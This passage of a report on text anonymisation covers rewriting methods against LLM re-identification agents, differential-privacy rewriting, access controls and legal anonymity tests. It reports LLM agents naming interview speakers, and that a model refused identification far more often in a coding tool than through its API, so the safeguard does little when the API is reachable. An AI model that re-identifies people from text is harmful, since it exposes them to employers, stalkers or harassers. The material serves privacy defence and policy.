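*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) tested rewriting against agents that could look things up, which the attackers in the tests above could not do. Li, Wen and Li ran an earlier attack on all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published and kept the 53 for which they could verify evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors.

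Their method, AURA, separates finding the risky passages from rewording them. A model with web search first lists details that could identify this particular speaker, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age and occupation. Another step summarises what a researcher would want from the interview. The adversarial loop then runs on the transcript, and software compares the result with the original to find the passages the loop changed. AURA blanks only those passages in the original and has a model fill the blanks in several ways. It discards versions that are still too specific and picks the one that leaks least, considering how much meaning was lost only to break ties.

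Three agents, running on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then tried to identify each speaker from the rewritten transcript. An attack counted as successful if any name the agent returned was correct.

To measure usefulness, the team paired 340 facts about who the speakers were with 732 about what they had said, making 4,758 pairs. An invented example is that the speaker is a laboratory chemist and checks every reference an AI supplies. Researchers need such pairs to compare groups of people. A language model judged how many pairs a reader could still recover.

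| Protection | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio (masks named entities) | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One request, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One request, minimal instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes, GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
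| AURA, speaker's own details added, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, speaker's own details added, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

Presidio drops out of the comparison because one request with detailed instructions did better on both privacy and meaning. Adversarial anonymisation drops out too, because AURA with the added details left fewer people identified and kept more pairs.

Most of the gain came from adding each speaker's own details to the eight standard attributes. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, this cut the average number of people identified from 10.7 to 3.3, while the share of pairs recovered fell by less than a point. The standard attributes are a guess about which details are quasi-identifiers, and they left out some of the most important ones for these speakers. The evidence for AURA's other idea, filling blanks instead of rewriting freely, is weaker. At eight attributes,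 filling blanks kept 6.4 points more of the pairs than the loop did, but the uncertainty range runs from almost zero to 12.7 points.

These 53 people were a hard test because a similar agent had already identified them. The sample is also small, so even when an agent named none of them, the true reidentification rate could plausibly be about 5%. The three attackers were weaker than the best models available later in the year, and the team checked names against its own earlier identifications, which the speakers had not confirmed. After the best rewriting, GPT-5.4-mini still named six or seven people, so at least 11 to 13% of this group remained exposed. Li, Wen and Li offer no guarantee against later models. They recommend testing each release with several attackers and telling participants about the remaining risk.

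### Rewriting with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy offers a guarantee against later models. To apply it to a single published text, a program has to randomise the wording, and what the guarantee covers depends on the unit the program protects.

When a program randomises each word or token (a piece of a word) separately, the privacy budgets add up. In the example from *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025), ten words with a budget of ε each use 10ε in total. The budgets for the sentences in a document, and for the documents from one user, add up in the same way. According to *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022), replacing words one by one also fixes the length of the output, which makes natural sentences harder to produce.

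To rewrite a sentence or document, the program turns the whole text into a list of numbers, adds noise to them, and has a model turn the result back into sentences.

A privacy guarantee for an author would have to cover everything that person has written, so it loses more meaning than a guarantee for any other unit. It also matters most to someone with a long posting history.

DP-Prompt, a widely used token-level method, shows why strong guarantees damage text. A language model paraphrases the original one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. In the version that *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) uses, the program rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then picks a token at random with probability proportional to exp(score ÷ T), where T is the temperature setting. Changing the original text can therefore change any token's probability by at most a factor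 of exp(2 ÷ T), so ε is 2 ÷ T per token. At T = 1.75, ε is 1.14, a guarantee about as strict as that of the randomised-response survey on tax cheating.

At that setting, though, the best token is at most 1.8 times (exp(1 ÷ 1.75)) as likely to be chosen as the worst. If only one token in a 32,000-token vocabulary fits, it comes up less than once in 18,000 draws. Raising its chance to one half requires an ε of about 21 per token. The privacy guarantee then allows the original text to change that token's probability by a factor of about a billion. Over a 100-token comment, the total ε is about 2,100, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

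Document-level methods face a similar problem, because their guarantee treats any two texts as neighbours. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) counts 10⁶⁰ possible texts of 20 words from a vocabulary of only 1,000. Under a strict guarantee, the output must be almost equally likely whichever of these the writer typed, so it can preserve almost none of the writer's meaning. Randomised response with 10⁶⁰ possible answers would need an ε of about 138 to return the true one half the time. In practice, document-level methods need an ε of around 1,000 to produce meaningful text, according to *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025). The DP-BART paper calls the resulting bound very weak.

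Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, tested these budgets in practice. They ran six methods at the same ε and had an attacker guess which of two original texts each output came from. One original was a short customer review that ended by asking that the writer's name not be shared. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the review almost word for word, while DP-BART returned "Click here to view the latest edition of SHARE THIS STORY". At ε = 10, DP-Prompt produced gibberish and DP-BART produced nothing.

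Across four datasets, the attacker gained almost nothing from text rewritten by the two methods that add noise to a whole sentence, even at an ε in the thousands. It gained much more from text rewritten by methods that protect tokens or small units of meaning. Part of the gap comes from the units, since an ε of 10 per token is a far larger privacy budget than an ε of 10 per sentence. But when the attacker saw DP-BART's noisy numbers before the model turned them back into words, it could tell the originals apart almost perfectly at high budgets. DP-BART's protection came largely from the model's failure to decode the numbers, so a better decoder would weaken it.

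The stated ε doesn't predict how even one method will behave. Frikha and colleagues ran DP-BART at ε = 2,500 and got text so close to the original that an attacker still inferred 62% of the attributes. In the *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* test, the same variant at the same ε often produced generic sentences.

Li, Wen and Li also tested DP-MLM, another method that protects tokens, on their interviews. At ε = 10 per token, no agent identified anyone, but a reader could recover none of the pairs of facts. At ε = 140, GPT-5.4-mini identified ten people and a reader could recover 59.3% of the pairs. AURA with the added details let agents identify fewer people and readers recover more pairs than DP-MLM at ε = 140, but it offers no formal privacy guarantee. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) reports the same pattern at ε = 100 and 500, where DP-MLM and DP-Prompt generally improved privacy but made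 the text much less useful.

*DP-IPI* (2026) weakens the privacy guarantee to keep the text useful, adding noise only to the indirect identifiers that software finds in hospital notes. The notes stayed about as useful as before, and significantly more useful than when noise was added to every word. But the guarantee covers only the passages the software finds, so the method again depends on deciding in advance what could identify someone.

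In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrite student forum posts in the style of a group of similar writers. A model drafts five versions of each post, each imitating posts by a different set of students. The method then uses a noisy average of the drafts' styles to choose which one to release. This made authors harder to recognise than in the original posts, though Li, Xu and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. All five drafts use the same summary of what the student wrote, so the method mostly hides style.

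### Protection by accident

Millions of people already have language models polish their writing for reasons unrelated to privacy. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. Polishing reduced the variation between writers in one measure of prose complexity by 21 to 50%, depending on the texts and the model. The meaning hardly changed, with 87% of the polished texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the originals on a scale where 1 means identical.

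The team also tested whether programs could still infer traits that writers had reported in questionnaires after their text was polished. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by about six points on average. For sex, the score fell from 0.694 to 0.623, where guessing would give about 0.5. After polishing, the programs more often guessed that writers were older, male or Democrats.

This is weak protection. The programs were trained on unpolished text, so an attacker who trained on polished text would probably recover some of the lost accuracy. The drop in variety is also small in bits. For a single measurement with a bell-shaped distribution, halving the variance removes only half a bit of identifying information, and singling out one person on Earth takes about 33 bits. Sourati and colleagues measured variety in style and did not try to identify anyone. A polished post still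 contains the same town, job and horse. Desai and colleagues found something similar when a model deliberately disguised people's style. The disguise protected reviewers far better than paper authors.

If most members of a forum have a model polish their posts, the few who don't may become easier to notice.

### Which details the reader needs

Every result so far fits the prediction that no rewriting can both keep all of a text's usefulness and remove all of the risk. AURA came closest, but it still lost about a quarter of the paired facts and left some people exposed.

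The loss was uneven, though. When AURA hid the eight standard attributes using GPT-4.1, a reader could recover 95.1% of the facts about what people had said but only 75.3% of the facts about who they were. A researcher who wants to know which complaints about AI are most common would lose very little, but one who wants to know whether junior chemists complain more than senior ones would lose a good deal, because that question depends on details that help identify the speaker. If a use needs none of the identifying details, rewriting could in principle remove almost all the risk while keeping almost all the useful information. The prediction therefore applies most strongly to publishers who release text for any purpose a reader might have.

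Yang and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, each extra edit reduced the risk only slightly while removing more of the useful content, much as extra noise did in the housing records. Where to stop depends on what the text is for, and the person who wrote it usually knows that best. The teacher on the forum can decide whether hiding the job is worth losing the joke, but a publisher has to make such decisions for hundreds of people at once.

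## Access limits, model refusals and the legal test of anonymity

A publisher can protect the people in hundreds of interviews by controlling who reads the text instead of rewriting it, as statistical agencies do with files that are too detailed to publish. Companies that run platforms and language models can also limit what people do with text that is already public.

### How agencies limit access

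The lightest control is a licence, under which a researcher promises not to identify anyone or pass the file on, and receives more detail than the public version contains. The strictest control is a secure research centre, where approved researchers work on detailed records using a computer with no internet connection. They can't copy anything out, and staff check each result before releasing it.

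These output checkers look for small groups and for results that together reveal information about one person. Suppose a researcher asks for the average pay of 41 nurses in a town, which is £34,500, and then for the average without the only night nurse, which is £34,000. Each average covers at least 40 people, but together they reveal the night nurse's pay, because 41 × £34,500 − 40 × £34,000 = £54,500.

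Many agencies organise these controls using the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. The table applies it to a collection of interviews.

| Control | What an agency checks | Example for interview transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Whether the use is proper | A study of how chemists use AI, with no need to know who they are |
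| Safe people | Whether the researcher will follow the rules | Training, a signed promise and loss of access for breaking it |
| Safe settings | Whether the workplace prevents misuse | A computer without web search or file export |
| Safe data | How much the data themselves reveal | Masked names and rewording of the most revealing passages |
| Safe outputs | Whether published results reveal anyone | Staff check each quotation |

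An agency can relax one control if it tightens another, so a secure room can hold more detailed data than a licensed file. A publisher that posts a file on the web, as Anthropic did with its 1,250 interviews, controls only what the file contains. Licensing the interviews would have reduced the number of people who could study them or search for the speakers. Switching to licensing now wouldn't restrict people who have already downloaded the file.

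Language models weaken two of these controls. A room without internet access used to keep out most auxiliary information, apart from what researchers remembered. A strong model installed in the room brings in much of that information. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, named conference reviewers without searching for anything. A centre could restrict researchers to a small model that contains little information about individuals, and instruct the model not to link records.

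Checking outputs is also harder because people who study interviews want to quote them. An average over 200 interviews hides each speaker, but a quotation contains one speaker's own words. Before releasing a quotation, staff could have a search agent try to identify the speaker, though this would show only what current models can find.

### Sharing Google's search data

In 2006 AOL put its users' searches on the web for anyone to download. Twenty years later, the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data in a more controlled way. Alphabet must give rival search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, after anonymising the people who searched.

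Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), sent the European Commission the Board's comments on the plan in May. The Board pointed out that the anonymisation covers only the person who typed a search. If someone searches for a neighbour's name, the query is still personal data about the neighbour, and the rival search engine has to treat it that way. The Board also warned that the measures might not be enough to anonymise data elsewhere, and asked the Commission to monitor how they work in practice.

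Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the European Data Protection Board, in its letter, called the click data "highly unique" but accepted anonymisation that relies partly on contracts. The Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, adopted two months after the letter, allow contract terms only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore the terms.

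Contracts are more defensible here than for a public release because the recipients are a few known companies that a regulator can inspect and that have a lot to lose. That would not be true of everyone who might download a public file of forum posts.

### Limits on bulk collection

Forum posts are already public, so a platform can't put them in a secure room, but it can make them harder to collect in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast outside programs can request user data, detecting automated scraping and restricting bulk exports.

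Suppose a site lets each visitor read 1,000 complete account histories a day. Collecting the 89,000 accounts in the Hacker News test would take about three months, and collecting a million would take nearly three years, though an attacker could shorten this by using many accounts or finding an old copy of the site. An employer or former partner trying to identify one particular account needs only one history, so the limit would not slow them down. Rate limits therefore protect people mainly against mass searches.

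A platform could also limit how much of an account's posting history strangers can see. This would make targeted attacks harder too, because accounts become easier to link as an attacker gathers more of their posts.

Controls on AI training address the separate risk that a model will recognise a writer without collecting anything. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommends that private companies skip websites that clearly oppose scraping and filter out some kinds of data. After collection, companies could also remove items with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, or pseudonymise the text.

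Filtering out phone numbers would not stop models from recognising writers, because they do so by connecting a name with a body of writing. Pseudonymising could help much more. If a company replaced the user name on every forum comment with a new random label, the model could learn from the comment without learning who wrote it. If a user's label stayed the same, the model could still learn which comments belong together. This method would not protect people who are quoted by name elsewhere, and it would not suit novels or signed articles. It might be a simple way to protect ordinary forum users, but nobody has published a test of how well it works.

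None of this affects models that companies have already trained.

### Refusals by the model

A model provider can train its models to decline requests to identify people, or block such requests before the model sees them. Desai and colleagues counted how often this happened when they asked models to name writers. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, or 26%. Through the API, which programmers use to send requests directly, it gave no answer for 14, or 1.1%. Anthropic's filters blocked three of those, and the model refused the other 11.

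The study does not explain the gap. The software around the model is a likely cause, since tools such as Claude Code add their own instructions to each request. A safeguard in one product does little to protect writers if people can reach the same model without it.

Fable 5.2 correctly named about 390 of the 1,258 writers through the API. At the higher refusal rate of 26%, it would still have named about 290 if the refusals had fallen evenly across the comments.

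Some apparent refusals do not protect writers' privacy. Besides the 11 written refusals, Fable 5.2 answered "anonymous" for 151 texts across all the public collections, mostly because it found too little evidence. Only 50 of these 162 responses mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. A model that declines only when it doesn't know the answer avoids guessing, which is useful, but it does not protect the writers it recognises.

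Providers' usage policies generally forbid customers to violate other people's privacy, so a provider has grounds to close an account if it notices a violation. Violations are hard to detect or refuse when each request looks harmless on its own, which is why Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic that providers can block reidentification attacks. A provider could look for patterns across many requests, but a recruiter who summarises thousands of professional profiles may look much like an attacker. Closer monitoring also reduces customers' own privacy, because the provider reads more of what they write.

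Refusing every request to identify a writer would also be unwise. A historian may want to know who wrote an unsigned letter, and a forum moderator may suspect that a banned harasser has returned under a new name. Publishers need to run the attack on their own documents before releasing them, as the Swiss researchers recommended for court rulings. A complete refusal would prevent careful publishers from running this test, while attackers could still use other models.

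Those other models include open-weight ones, which run on the user's own machine, so no provider can refuse requests or monitor use. Their developers can act only before release, for instance by removing names from the training text. Provider safeguards may still matter for recognising a writer from a single text, a task on which the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did poorly. But open-weight models that could search the web were among the best at naming interviewees. The search company can see these models' queries and could limit automated use, but it cannot easily tell why someone is looking for a chemist in a particular city.

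### Means reasonably likely to be used

The law still decides who is responsible for data when technical controls can't stop an attack. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identified or identifiable people, but not anonymous data. People are identifiable if someone could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explains how to apply that phrase. The Board adopted this draft in July 2026 to update guidance from 2014. Public comments closed on 30 October, so the final version may differ.

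In the Board's account, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In one of its examples, a street camera shows several people in black suits and several with dogs, but only one person in a black suit with a dog, so that person is identifiable among the people there. By the same reasoning, a forum account with a stable user name can be personal data for the forum even if nobody knows who owns it.

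A publisher can disregard a method of identification if using it would be impossible, illegal or take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The remaining chance of identification must be insignificant, though not zero. Cheap models weaken several of the reasons a publisher might give for disregarding a method.

- **Cost.** The Board thinks that time and money rarely rule out known attacks, and expects AI agents to make them cheaper still. It adds that AI may also reduce the time needed to combine public information from many places.
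- **Skill.** If a business partner could not identify anyone itself but could easily hire someone who can, the method counts. Paying for a language model is an easier version of the same thing.
- **Motivation.** The Board warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. An agent that links two files during an ordinary analysis is an example.
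- **Illegality.** Publishers can generally assume that people obey the law, unless evidence suggests otherwise, such as weak enforcement or gains that outweigh the cost of breaking it. Identification on a private computer is cheap and hard to detect.

The publisher also has to consider everyone who might receive the data. The EU's Court of Justice has held that, for a press release, this includes investigative journalists, who are better at research than most people. A file on the open web should therefore withstand reidentification attempts by any capable reader. For a file in a secure room, the publisher considers the researchers, staff who make mistakes, hackers and authorities with legal powers. Access controls can shorten the list of people whose abilities matter, but the Board does not accept them as sufficient by themselves.

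Precision also matters in this test. The Board describes someone who tries to infer the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation, gets one right and cannot tell which one. This does not count as identification. An attack in which 5% of the proposed names are correct might not count for the same reason, although it could harm many people. Fable 5.2's stated confidence, however, helps to separate right names from wrong ones.

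A file counts as anonymous only if the protection works for every person in it. Otherwise, the holder must treat all of it as personal data unless it handles the exposed records separately. Even a few correct names among Wen and Li's 43 matches would bring all of Anthropic's interview file under the GDPR.

The draft proposes checking whether any record is unique, whether anyone can link a record to other data, and whether anyone can infer something specific and meaningful about a person. Interview transcripts always fail the uniqueness check, because no two people give the same answers. Data that fails one check needs further analysis to determine whether it is anonymous.

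The check on inference resembles differential privacy. It excludes any inference that someone could draw equally well without the person's own record. The statement that green is a popular colour may suggest that Connor likes green, but that does not make it personal data. The post about the bairns' school holidays would be different, because the guess about where its writer lives depends on the writer's own words.

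### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them, as the Court of Justice confirmed on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. It had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments.

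The Court rejected the SRB's argument that it did not have to inform the commenters if their comments were anonymous to Deloitte. The duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the SRB knew who they were. But the Court also accepted that coded data need not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

The distinction between holding and lacking the key works best for tables, but these were written comments, and the text of a comment can identify its writer. Suppose a comment mentioned that the writer put the proceeds of a family restaurant in Seville into the bank's shares in 2016. A recipient with a search agent might find the writer without the SRB's list. The ruling allows for this because the outcome depends on what the recipient can do, but a recipient's abilities can now change whenever it buys a better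 model.

If the recipient is likely to pass the comments to someone else who could identify the writers, the Board considers the comments personal data for the recipient as well. A recipient that intends to publish the comments therefore can't treat them as anonymous just because it lacks the skill to identify the writers itself.

### The British and American tests

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends a motivated intruder test, in which the publisher of a dataset imagines a reasonably competent person who has no prior knowledge of the people in the data but wants to identify one of them. This intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records and can ask people questions, but has no specialist skills and does not break the law.

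Language models make this test stricter without any change to its wording. When the regulator first published it in 2012, matching writing styles across thousands of accounts was a specialist skill, but now an ordinary person can pay for it. The test has also become easier to run. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid for their search agent, trying to identify all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviewees would have cost $1,250 to $5,000. A publisher that ran this test would still need to consider colleagues and relatives, who start with knowledge that the imagined intruder lacks.

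In 2018 Britain made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly reidentify de-identified personal data without the consent of whoever de-identified them, with defences that cover some research. The law may deter companies and researchers, but it probably has less effect on someone using an open-weight model at home.

In the United States, hospitals that don't use the Safe Harbor list can ask an expert to judge the risk. The expert must determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient, from the notes alone or combined with other reasonably available information, is very small, and must document the analysis. The US health department sets no numerical threshold for "very small". It says some experts certify data only for a limited period, because technology and the available information change.

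Expert determination can adapt to language models better than Safe Harbor can, because a competent expert would have to take the published attacks into account. But two experts may reach different conclusions, and a certificate issued before web-search agents existed may be based on an attacker who couldn't search as widely.

| Test | Attacker to consider | Risk allowed | Effect of cheap, capable models |
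|---|---|---|---|
| EU: means reasonably likely | Anyone likely to obtain the data | Insignificant | Cost and lack of skill rule out fewer attacks |
| UK: motivated intruder | A competent, determined person without specialist skills | Remote | The model supplies skills the person lacks |
| US: expert determination | Anticipated recipients | Very small | More information is reasonably available |

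### The EU's unfinished reform

The EU is also debating whether to change its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Under one of them, information would not count as personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could. The Commission presented this as reflecting the Court's ruling. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected jointly. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

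National governments dropped the new definition from their draft in February 2026. France welcomed keeping the existing one "as interpreted" by the Court in its latest rulings, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). The governments' final position, agreed on 21 October, keeps the current definition, adds wording on pseudonymisation and includes changes on using personal data to train AI. Rudl (2026) sums up those changes in the title *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection").

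The European Parliament had not settled its position by then, and GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counted more than 1,000 amendments proposed by members. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has a position, and the existing definition applies in the meantime. Dropping the new wording does not undo the ruling, so anonymity in EU law still depends partly on who holds the data.

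### Should released text always count as identifiable?

Some people would treat released text as identifiable whatever the publisher has done to it, and Lermen and colleagues come close to this view. They recall that researchers found withholding structured data was generally the only effective way to protect it, and suggest that text deserves similar reconsideration. The Board's guidelines offer a cautious "simplified approach", in which an organisation ignores differences between recipients and considers whether anyone at all could identify someone.

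The best reason for this view is that a release is permanent while attackers keep improving. The Board says that anonymous data become personal again if identification becomes likely enough, and recommends periodic reassessment. But a publisher that finds a problem five years later can't recall the copies. Interviewees may also have lost rights in the meantime, because organisations that hold anonymous data don't have to tell people about the data or delete them on request.

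Defenders of a risk-based test reply that the absolute view would discourage organisations from protecting data. *Context Is Not a Loophole* argues that if anonymising data for a particular setting becomes too unattractive, organisations will keep using personal data under heavier and less transparent arrangements. A hospital that gains no legal advantage from careful rewriting has less reason to pay for it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". Courts that fear imperfect anonymisation may publish fewer rulings, as German courts apparently have.

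They can also point out that some text gives an attacker almost no clues about who wrote it. Under the Board's draft, answers to an opinion survey may pass the linkage check if they contain no demographic details that someone could trace to a person. A comment such as "The bus is always late" reveals very little about its author, even to a stronger model.

For long first-person texts on the open web, the absolute view fits the evidence better. These texts contain many details, anyone can attack them with any future model, and a collection of hundreds will probably include someone who is easy to find. Treating them as anonymous assumes that nobody in the collection has left enough traces elsewhere to be identified.

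The risk-based view is stronger when the publisher keeps control of the data. If ten trained researchers read rewritten interviews in a secure room, the publisher can list who has access, limit their tools and withdraw access if the risk grows. An absolute rule would treat this release and an open download alike, although the download puts the person interviewed at much greater risk.
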